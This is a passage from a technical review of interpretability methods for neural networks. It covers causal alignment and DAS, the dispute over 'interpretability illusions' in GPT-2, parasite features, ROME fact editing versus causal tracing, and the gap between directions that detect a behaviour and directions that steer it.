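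The XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by trying to assign their variables to every possible group of neurons. Both algorithms fit with an IIA of 1. They found 159 perfect alignments in total, not counting those contained in a larger one. These alignments matched variables directly to groups of neurons, without any rotation or learned nonlinear map, so allowing only linear maps would not have ruled them out.

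They also worked in the other direction, first finding circuits that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each.

In a broader set of experiments, Méloux and colleagues varied the size of the hidden layers. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

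These networks may exaggerate the problem. Apart from added noise, two binary inputs allow only four cases, so few swaps could distinguish one explanation from another. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. This shows that several circuits can work in a network trained on more complex data, but those layers had only three neurons each, and the test did not count alignments. It is unclear how common the problem is in large language models. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects it to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

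### Restricting the map

The simplest response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. As with linear probes, the reason is that later components can easily use a variable that a linear map can extract, but may be unable to use one that only a complicated nonlinear map can extract.

A linear map can miss variables that a network uses. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that remember sequences by storing each symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. They knew of no confirmed case in which a pretrained large language model represents a causal variable nonlinearly, but this could be because most of the methods researchers use are designed to find linear representations.

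Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A restricted map may miss the variable, but an unrestricted one can match almost anything, and there is no agreed way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. It would help to use a control like those for probes, fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and discounting a high IIA if the copy does as well. The complex maps for Pythia fail this test. Rotations do better, although Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

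### Testing the match on new inputs

Another response is to require the match to hold for inputs unlike those used to find it. Ordinary held-out examples may be too similar, since the nonlinear maps succeeded on them even in untrained Pythia models. Those examples reused names from the maps' training data. When Sutter and colleagues tested with completely different names, the IIA was low. The maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to identify their order.

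Geiger, Harding and Icard's reply centres on generalization. They compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. They accept that a network can implement an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map is contrived, because the map still gives the experimenter control over the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation.

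They think a good explanation should predict what happens in new situations. If a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the child should also solve it with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. Similarly, a model that checks whether a price lies in a given range should still succeed when the currency changes. They cite research in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on such variations.

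Generalization is a good test of whether a map has memorised its training data. It is less useful for distinguishing the two ways of computing XOR, because they give the same answer on every input. Only a swap for which they make different predictions could distinguish them, and both may still pass if each has its own alignment.

### Accepting several explanations

Some explanations can be true together. In the equality network, the algorithm that computes only the first equality before the final step is a less detailed version of the one that computes both, so it is unsurprising that both have high IIA at layer 1.

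Other explanations conflict, because they give the network different intermediate variables or put the same variable in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that conflicting explanations may still be acceptable for practical purposes. They point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

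For researchers who want a single explanation, they propose combining several criteria or using stricter tests that also account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

Someone who only wants to predict the effect of a swap can use any alignment that predicts it reliably. But to claim that the network computes a variable in one particular group of neurons, they need evidence against the alignments that place the variable elsewhere.

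## When a successful swap does not show what the model normally does

Counterfactual use is the claim that a model's output in ordinary runs depends on a variable through a particular site. For this to be true, a change in the variable must change the activation at the site, and that same change in the activation must change the output.

Suppose two inputs differ only in the variable, and let Δ be the difference between their activations at the site. If the variable had taken its other value, the activation would have changed by all of Δ. Whole-state patching reproduces this change by copying the site's entire activation from the source run into the base run. Patching along a learned direction, given by a unit vector d, changes the activation only by (d·Δ)d, the part of Δ that lies along d. In ordinary runs, that part may never occur without the rest. A successful swap along d therefore shows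 that the direction can be used to edit the network's behavior, but not that the network normally uses it.

### A direction that passes every test

The three-unit network described earlier has hidden values (x, 0, x) and the output 2·h2 + h3 = x. Unit h1 holds x but does not affect the output, h2 is dormant, and h3 carries x to the output. Makelov and colleagues point out that an experimenter can also make the network output x′ by patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction that mixes h1 and h2 and leaves out h3.

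Let x = 3 in the base run and x′ = 5 in the source run. The component along v is 3/√2 in the base run and 5/√2 in the source run, so the patch adds (2/√2)·v = (1, 1, 0). The hidden values become (4, 1, 3), and the output is 2·1 + 3 = 5. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h1 and adds half of it to h2, which the output weight then multiplies by 2 to give the full difference.

The direction v also passes the necessity and sufficiency tests. In the table, u is the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, perpendicular to v.

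| Site | Output after copying it from the source run | Output after removing it | Output after removing everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| v | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| u | 1 | 6 | −3 |
| h1 and h2 together | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The results for v and h3 are identical, and a probe can recover x from either. But v lies in the plane formed by h1 and h2, and copying or removing that whole plane leaves the output at 3. The plane also contains u, which has the opposite effect. When x rises from 3 to 5 in an ordinary run, the change along v would raise the output by 2 and the change along u would lower it by 2. These changes always happen together and cancel, but patching along v alone changes the output because it leaves out the offsetting change along u.

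If the patched direction makes an angle α with h1, the patch changes h2 by cos α · sin α times the difference between the inputs. This change is largest at 45 degrees, where the direction is an equal mixture of the two units.

### A learned direction in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, and the name mover heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task.

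The researchers used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the order of the names, first among the MLP's 3,072 neurons and then in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested each direction by patching between sentences that differed only in whether they began "Then, Mary and John" or "Then, John and Mary". The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. At 100 per cent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above that the wrong name has the higher average logit.

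| What they copied | Reduction in logit difference (%) | Answers switched to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Part of that direction that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Part of that direction that the name movers can read | 127.5 | 63.1 |

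The MLP's second matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on its output. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the dimensions perpendicular to them form its row space. The learned MLP direction was a nearly equal mixture of the two. When Makelov and colleagues patched only the row-space part, most of the effect disappeared. The null-space part also distinguished the two orders of names much better than the row-space part did. The patch therefore seems to work as it does along v, by using a difference along a disconnected direction to change the activation along a nearly dormant one.

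The patch's effect hardly depended on the MLP's weights. The researchers trained DAS on an MLP with random weights, patched along the direction it found, and added the resulting change in that MLP's output to the real layer's output. This reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. They argue that similar directions probably exist in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The neurons receive the signal as part of their input, so some disconnected direction will usually reflect it. The MLP's second matrix can write to any direction in the residual stream, so some pattern of neuron activity will reproduce the signal.

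The MLP might instead contain two subspaces that really do carry the order of the names but cancel each other, like v and u. Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for any particular layer. They think it unlikely as a general explanation, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in one MLP after another.

The direction in the residual stream has much better support. It kept nearly all of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the name movers can't read. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name movers' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The heads that signal the order of the names write to it. These findings are evidence for both links that counterfactual use requires. The residual stream is also a safer place to search than an MLP, because every update to a token's position passes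 through it and no earlier component can bypass the patch.

### The dispute over these directions

Makelov and colleagues call directions like the one in the MLP "interpretability illusions". Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reveal how networks distribute information.

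They first applied the row-space test to h3, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the unit that the small network uses. Because the output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), they split h3's direction, (0, 0, 1), into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a row-space part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With x = 1 and x′ = 5, patching h3 raises the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the row-space part raises it only to 1.8. By this calculation h3 keeps only 20 per cent of its effect, so it would fail the test too.

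The 20 per cent figure holds only if the row-space part is used at its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define the test as patching along the line that this part spans, which means rescaling the part to a length of 1. Rescaling removes the discrepancy, because the patch then adds (0, 1.6, 0.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger.

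Even with the corrected calculation, the test cannot identify h3 as the unit that the network uses, with or without rescaling. The row-space part of v points in the same direction as that of h3, so after rescaling v also keeps its full effect. Without rescaling, v keeps 40 per cent, twice as much as h3. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has up to 768 dimensions and two learned directions can have quite different row-space parts.

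Wu and colleagues also point out that a network's activations can vary along directions that don't affect later components. In the small network, for example, the activations that real inputs produce all lie along (1, 0, 1), which includes the disconnected unit h1. An accurate description of how a variable changes the activations may therefore include a disconnected part, so finding such a part doesn't show that the description is false.

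Their next objection is that linear algebra has no preferred basis. One can describe the small network as computing x − x + x, where v contributes the first x, u subtracts it and h3 adds it again. One can equally say that v carries x to the output while u and h3 cancel. The plane formed by u and h3 passes the same test as the plane formed by h1 and h2, because copying it from the source run gives (4, −1, 5) and leaves the output at 3. A rotation of the hidden layer gives v the role that h3 had. Makelov and colleagues describe this rotation themselves and say that the distinction between the three units is artificial in such a small network.

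They reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They regard the boundaries between components as meaningful because heads and MLPs usually do different kinds of work. The accusation of illusion therefore depends on which parts of a network one assumes are natural units. That assumption is reasonable for an MLP and an attention head, but much less so for two groups of neurons in the same layer.

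Wu and colleagues also question the experimental evidence. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 per cent of the answers (its IIA), although GPT-2 gives the right answer about 91 per cent of the time. They interpret this score as a failure to find any relevant structure. In earlier work on another model, they found an IIA of around 85 per cent. A researcher who used IIA would have concluded, correctly, that the MLP doesn't carry the order of the names.

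They argue that a percentage reduction in the logit difference can be misleading. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. This criticism is fair, but GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.3 in these experiments. A 46.7 per cent reduction is therefore about 1.5, which divides the odds on the right name by between four and five.

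A low IIA is also weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues repeated the search on each attention head in layer 8 and found an IIA of 0 per cent for each, including the two that earlier work had identified as carrying the signal. The heads' combined output had an IIA of about 48 per cent. When several components share a signal, changing one of them rarely changes the model's answer, which is why Makelov and colleagues preferred the logit difference.

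The last objection concerns a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned directions that changed facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the city where a landmark is. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that the algorithm being tested was then "return the source run's answer", which describes any model that gives an answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts. This weakens the second experiment but not the one on names, where the test sentences used names, objects, places and a template absent from training.

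The two groups agree that patching along the MLP direction changes the model's preference and that patching the whole MLP doesn't. They disagree about whether to call the hidden pathway an illusion or a real but latent part of the network's causal structure. The choice of label doesn't affect a claim about counterfactual use, because the model doesn't use a pathway on inputs where that pathway is latent.

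### Learned effects larger than the network's own

In the residual stream, swapping the learned direction reduced the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, while swapping the whole state reduced it by 123.6 per cent. Researchers often treat a larger effect as better evidence that a direction isolates the variable. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that much of the extra effect comes from how DAS is trained.

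Let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each entry changes. To a first approximation, patching the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Patching along a unit vector d changes it by

e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ).

If the directions d₁, …, dₙ are perpendicular to one another and together span the whole space, then

e(d₁) + … + e(dₙ) = w·Δ.

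A part's effect can therefore exceed the total effect only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. The formula is exact for the three-unit network because the network is linear. The effects of v, u and h3 are 2, −2 and 2. They add up to 2, which is the effect of changing the input from 3 to 5.

For one pair of inputs, the largest effect that any single direction can have is

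½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|),

where |w| and |Δ| are the lengths of the two vectors. In the small network w = (0, 2, 1) and Δ = (2, 0, 2), so the maximum is about 4.16. Patching along the best direction would give an output of about 7.16, although the source run itself outputs only 5. This direction lies halfway between w and Δ. It exploits both the way the activations differ and the way the output responds, without having to match either.

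The training objective determines how close a learned direction gets to this maximum. DAS usually minimises the cross-entropy of the desired answer, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. This loss keeps falling until that probability reaches 1, even after the patch has reproduced the full effect of the source input.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than replacing the input in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the effect of replacing the input. They then trained from the same starting directions with a squared error that penalised any departure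 from that effect. The resulting directions typically had an effect within about 3 per cent of that of replacing the input.

The same thing happened inside the networks. In six models with up to about a billion parameters, directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites, where a site is the last token of one region of the sentence at one layer. At 4,300 sites, the learned direction changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even when one other region at the same layer was patched too. The median size of these effects was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the input, but a tenth were above 43 per cent.

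In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B had to judge a film review containing the phrase "I cherished it". At layer 10, copying the verb's whole state from a negative review produced about 9 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole review, while a learned direction produced 86 per cent. When the researchers held all later attention weights at their base-run values, the learned direction's effect fell to 9 per cent, so it had worked mainly by changing how much later heads attended to particular words. Across all the sites, freezing attention removed 58 per cent of the learned directions' extra effect over whole-state patching, while whole-state patching kept 90 per cent of its own effect.

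Using a squared error doesn't solve the problem by itself. When Tanyel and Ayvaz set its target to the effect of replacing the whole input, the directions inside the networks still had a larger effect than whole-state patching, by nearly as much as with cross-entropy. The results came close to whole-state patching only when the target was the effect of patching the whole state at each site.

These findings matter for benchmarks that rank methods by effect size, such as CausalGym, where the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those for whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's maps for six models and found that almost all of DAS's lead came from producing larger effects than whole-state patching at the same sites. The lead is therefore not evidence that DAS found better locations.

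An excess doesn't show that a direction is wrong, however. Swapping the residual-stream direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, yet independent evidence supports that direction. A direction can also be misleading without an excess. In the three-unit network, swapping v has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole hidden layer.

### Parasite features

The learned MLP direction in GPT-2 at least linked two signals about the same variable. *Parasite Features* shows that a linear map can also join a readable direction to an unrelated steering direction, so that the combination looks like a variable the model computes.

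The researchers first consider an English model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. Suppose someone proposes instead that it uses a singular verb after masculine subjects and a plural verb after feminine ones. No competent model follows that rule. But the activations may contain one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If a map connects the two directions, swapping the gender can change the verb.

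Two coordinates are enough to show the mechanism in a more plausible case, the carried 1 in an addition. Suppose the coordinate r is 1 when the units digits produce a carry and −1 when they don't, and that later layers ignore it. Another coordinate, s, is 0 on every prompt. Raising it by more than 3 adds 10 to the model's answer, and lowering it by more than 3 subtracts 10. Now define the candidate variable by a map with the coordinates

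(r, s − 2r).

To swap the variable, the experimenter replaces the first coordinate with its source value, leaves the second unchanged and undoes the map. This adds 2(r_source − r_base) to s. If only the source prompt has a carry, s rises by 4 and the answer rises by 10. If only the base prompt has one, they fall by the same amounts. If both have a carry or neither does, s and the answer don't change. Every swap gives the result expected from the carrying algorithm, although r has no effect on s in ordinary runs.

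A rotation can't do this as easily, because it has to read and write along the same unit vector. In this example, a rotation could change s by at most 1, which is too little to affect the answer. More general linear maps can read along one vector, write along another, and amplify the signal by any amount.

The paper proves that an invertible linear map can always produce such a match if three conditions hold. One direction must separate the inputs into two groups. Pushing the activation far enough along another direction must change the output in the required way. The groups must also be compact enough that a single amplification factor can change the output when the source and base come from different groups, without letting ordinary variation within a group change it. The two directions can be perpendicular and have unrelated meanings. The paper also proves a version for rotations under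 stricter conditions.

They used maps that rotate the activation and then apply a general linear map to only two of its coordinates. This was enough to make gender control verb number in Pythia-1B. They then looked for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which solves over 99 per cent of two-digit additions. Adding 27 and 64 needs a carry but adding 18 and 11 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second prompt into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations often failed to do this, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded with high accuracy.

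To test whether the model used what the map had found at layer 20, the researchers moved activations to different points in the two-dimensional subspace and recorded the model's answers. Prompts with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but both clusters lay in a region where the answer stayed the same. The direction that raised or lowered the answer by 10 was perpendicular to the direction that separated the clusters. For comparison, the researchers examined subject-verb agreement, where singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

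Removing the whole two-dimensional subspace left the model's accuracy on addition at 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent in the intact model. The researchers conclude that this subspace can control the answer but that addition doesn't depend on it.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because later layers may have compensated for the removal. The researchers acknowledge this, and self-repair makes it a real possibility. The model could also hold another copy of the carry or recompute it from the digits. Accuracy can drop only slightly even when the model's preference for the right answer drops a lot. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12 per cent on average, with a variation of 0.13 points, so the carry subspace may even have contributed slightly.

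A further experiment avoids this problem by using the same kind of map to make the carry raise or lower the answer by each number from 1 to 9 in turn, instead of by 10. Each version succeeded on at least 96.6 per cent of swaps. No sensible method of addition adds 7 to the answer because the units digits produced a carry. The map's success with 10 is therefore little evidence that the model uses the carry to add 10. The experiment doesn't rule out a carry variable, which could be elsewhere in the model or in a nonlinear form.

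### Checking a learned direction

Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training data, but it may miss a false match created by geometry that all inputs of a given kind share. The MLP direction in GPT-2 worked on new names and a new template. In another experiment in *Parasite Features*, a map made the topic of a sentence, food or entertainment, control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. The map still worked on words absent from its training data, multiplying the odds of the intended judgement by about 37 on average. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that excess effects persisted on held-out pairs but often disappeared when the new sentences had a different construction.

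Another check compares the patched activation with those that occur in ordinary runs. In the three-unit network, patching along v sets h2 to 1, which no input does. But patching h3 gives the hidden values (3, 0, 5), which no input produces either, because h1 and h3 are equal on every input. This mismatch is harmless because h1 has no effect on the output. Requiring patched activations to look normal in every respect would therefore reject h3, the unit that carries the signal, so the check must focus on directions that affect the output. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found that the MLP's contribution to the name-order signal barely distinguished the two orders before the patch but distinguished them strongly afterwards.

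Parasite features can pass even this version. Their steering direction may be active on other inputs, so the patched activation can fall in a region the model reaches on those inputs but not on the prompts in the experiment. The size of the change can be a warning sign when the map can amplify it. In the example of the carried 1, a swap moves the activation by about 4.5, although the activations of the two prompts may differ by only 2. This warning sign is absent when patching along a single direction, because the change (d·Δ)d is never longer than Δ.

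Ablation results depend on how much the experimenter removes. Removing v alone makes the output 0, which seems to confirm that the network needs v, but removing the whole plane that contains v has no effect. For a learned direction in a larger model, it is therefore worth removing the whole component, or at least the subspace that contains both the readable and the steering directions. If performance does not drop, the experimenter still has to rule out self-repair.

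Comparison with whole-state patching is the most direct test of counterfactual use, because whole-state patching measures what the site passes on when its activation changes as it would in an ordinary run. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the learned direction's effect as a multiple of the whole-state effect. If the learned direction has a significant effect but the whole state does not, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. This comparison rules out the MLP direction in GPT-2 as evidence of use, and it should also rule out the gender feature. "Man" and "woman" are both singular, so copying the subject's whole state from one sentence to the other should leave the verb singular.

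The whole state is a suitable reference for only some swaps. In the equality task, the algorithm can predict "false" after a swap between two inputs whose answers are both "true". Whole-state patching carries over everything at the site, including parts that should stay the same under the algorithm, so it may produce "true" instead. The whole-state effect can also be misleadingly small if the two inputs differ in a second variable that pushes the output the other way. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked for this in sentences where both the noun and its number changed. The excess was about the same when they changed only the number, so a second variable was not the cause there. A site may also have an effect only together with several others, and testing one or two sites would miss it.

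The experiment with the numbers from 1 to 9 suggests another control, similar to the random tags that Hewitt and Liang used for probes. A researcher can fit the same kind of map to an algorithm that the model certainly doesn't follow. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the score isn't evidence for the proposal. Unlike ablation, this control doesn't depend on how the rest of the network responds to damage. It can reject a map that is too flexible, but a map that passes may still use a direction like v. To rule that out, the researcher has to find which components write the variable to the direction in ordinary runs and which read it from there, as Makelov and colleagues did in GPT-2's residual stream.

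## Why a fact can be edited where it was not located

A successful change to a model's activations or weights doesn't show that the model normally uses the site that was changed. For weights, the best-known evidence comes from edits to factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which restores clean activations in a corrupted run, to decide which weights to edit. The edits worked, but edits to layers where tracing finds little sign of the fact worked almost as well.

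### Rank-one editing

The method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes one MLP's second matrix, W, which turns neuron activations into the MLP's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that links keys to values. A key k is the pattern of neuron activity at the last token of a subject, such as "Space Needle", and the value Wk is the MLP's output for that key. To make the model output that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes three steps.

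1. Compute the key by placing the subject after 50 short random texts and averaging the neurons' activations at its last token.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP writes v at that token. The loss also penalises changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
3. Change the matrix so that k produces v:

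W′ = W + abᵀ, where a = v − Wk and b = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C measures how the neurons' activations vary together on Wikipedia text. The added matrix abᵀ has rank one, so all its columns are multiples of the vector a. Because b·k = 1, the new matrix gives W′k = Wk + a = v. For any other activation x, the output changes by (b·x)a, and this choice of b keeps those changes as small as possible on typical text.

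For example, suppose C is the identity matrix and k = (2, 1), so b = (0.4, 0.2). An activation of (1, −2) gives b·x = 0, so the edit has no effect on it. An activation of (2, 0) gives 0.8, so it receives 80 per cent of the change. Side effects are therefore most likely for subjects whose keys are similar to k.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the new answer was more probable than the old one for practically every edited prompt and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing.

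To test the premise that an editor should change the weights that hold a fact, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best to paraphrases around layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. The researchers took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts, but they did not expect each fact to have a unique location. They conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any given fact.

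That comparison used averages over many facts. It left open whether tracing a particular fact helps an editor choose a layer for it.

### Comparing tracing with editing fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that the model already knew. Tracing scores for many of these facts peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. The researchers edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured success with a rewrite score:

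(P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before),

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. If an edit raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. For the tracing score, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewriting success was −0.13, so facts with stronger tracing effects there were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

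The researchers then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in editing success they could explain with the choice of layer, the tracing score, or both. They repeated this for paraphrases of the prompt, for similar subjects whose facts should not change, and for the average of the three editing scores.

| Measure of success | Layer alone (%) | Tracing alone (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
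| Rewrite score | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrases | 27.9 | 0.1 | 30.3 |
| Similar subjects left unchanged | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Average of the three | 62.0 | 0.3 | 62.9 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 94.7 per cent mostly reflects the contrast between the last layer, where this kind of edit can hardly work, and the eight others tested, where it almost always does. The average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except the last. For the scores to vary as much as they did, the last layer's average must have been close to zero. This is probably because no attention layer follows the last MLP, so whatever that MLP writes at the subject's position can't reach the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer.

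Nearly all the edits at layer 6 succeeded, so there was very little variation in success for tracing to predict. The correlation of −0.13 at that layer is therefore weak evidence that tracing and editing are at odds.

The other measures are a better test because they are further from the ceiling, but tracing still gave almost no help in choosing a layer. For paraphrases, the choice of layer leaves 72 per cent of the variance unexplained, and adding the tracing score reduces this only to 70 per cent. The average of the three scores had a slightly negative relation with tracing at most layers.

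The result also does not depend on facts being spread across many layers. Hase and colleagues selected 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, adding tracing to the regression raised the explained variance in rewrite scores only from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent. They found similar results in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with zero ablation instead of tracing.

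### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing and ROME differ in task as well as location. Tracing starts from a corrupted prompt and restores the true answer, while ROME starts from a normal prompt and introduces a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. One erased the true answer, one strengthened it, and one made the model give the answer it produces when the subject is corrupted by noise. The fourth, Fact Forcing, came closest to tracing because it adds noise to the subject and changes the weights until the model gives the true answer.

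They tried each task with ROME, with its multi-layer version, and with ordinary gradient descent on the weights of one or five MLP layers. Tracing was most informative for Fact Forcing with gradient descent on five layers, where it explained 10 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores by itself. Adding it to the choice of layer raised the variance explained from 63.4 to 66.6 per cent. Tracing barely helped for Fact Forcing with ROME, where the same addition raised the figure from 42.2 to 42.5 per cent. It did not help with erasing facts either, although knowing where a fact is stored would seem most useful for that.

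Even Fact Forcing differs from tracing, because tracing can only restore activations that the model produced on the clean prompt, whereas an edit can make a layer output any vector that leads to the right answer.

### Edits at random attention heads

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a case where the location seemed to matter until the researchers improved the edit. They wanted Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, to give more truthful answers to questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each head to distinguish true answers from false ones and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.

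Their first edit added a fixed vector to each selected head's output. The vector pointed from the head's average activation on false answers to its average on true ones. They scored the results by multiplying truthfulness by informativeness, so that a model could not do well by refusing to answer. Editing the selected heads worked far better than editing 16 random sets of 16 heads, many of which had no noticeable effect.

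For the second edit, the researchers trained the change instead of calculating it from averages. Let o be the combined output of a layer's heads and W the matrix that writes it to the residual stream. A rank-one change to W gives

(W + caᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)c.

The weight change is therefore equivalent to adding a vector c scaled by a·o, which varies with the input. To confine the edit to chosen heads, the researchers set c = Wb and let b be nonzero only in those heads' entries. They then trained a and b to make true answers more probable relative to false ones.

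With this edit, the 16 selected heads did about as well as training the same kind of change across all the model's heads, but the random sets often did just as well. The researchers then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them, none of which had an accurate probe, also matched the result of training all the heads.

In the single-head result, the edit is applied to only one head, but its strength a·o can depend on every head in the same layer. A head can therefore be a good place to edit even if it carries no information about truth. The choice of head did matter, since 19 of the 24 sampled heads did less well than the other five. But if the sample is representative, about 200 heads in the model would work, so a successful edit at one of them does not show that it is the one place where the model represents truthfulness.

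The probe-selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. A model can rank a true answer above a false one without being likely to write either, so these heads may matter more for ranking answers than for generating them.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap between reading a variable and steering with it. The researchers asked Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe could separate the two kinds of question perfectly, but the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of the questions about invented things.

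The researchers compared a direction for detecting invented entities with one for refusing to answer. They built both from the matrix that turns the residual stream into word scores. The detection direction was the average row for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average row for confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction contrasted words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". The angle between the two directions was 83 degrees in Gemma 2-2B and between 78 and 83 degrees across four models. An angle of 90 degrees means no alignment.

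This angle may reflect the word lists more than the models. Both lists have "I" on the favoured side and "The" on the opposed side, but they place "It" on different sides. If the rows for different words were perpendicular and equally long, these overlaps alone would produce a cosine of 0.11, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

Galeone and colleagues also warn against using the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction to predict whether steering will work. When Gemma wrote JSON, a single direction could be used to detect whether it would wrap the output in formatting marks, and adding that direction to the activations removed the marks every time. Yet a second detector for the same behaviour, built from average activations, was nearly perpendicular to that direction. Many different directions can detect a behaviour, so the angle for any one of them shows little.

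The steering experiments are more informative. The difference between the average activations for invented and real entities separated the two perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often. Adding the detection direction built from words reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent. With that direction rotated 15 degrees towards refusal, refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible ones, but the researchers did not test the unrotated direction on the same questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, rotation raised the refusal rate only from 85 to 90 per cent, a difference of one question.

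Agents that act in an environment also show a gap. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on a small grid, where it had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. A nonlinear probe used the activations at the last 12 tokens of the model's reasoning to predict how decided it was about its next move. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that was given the length of the reasoning.

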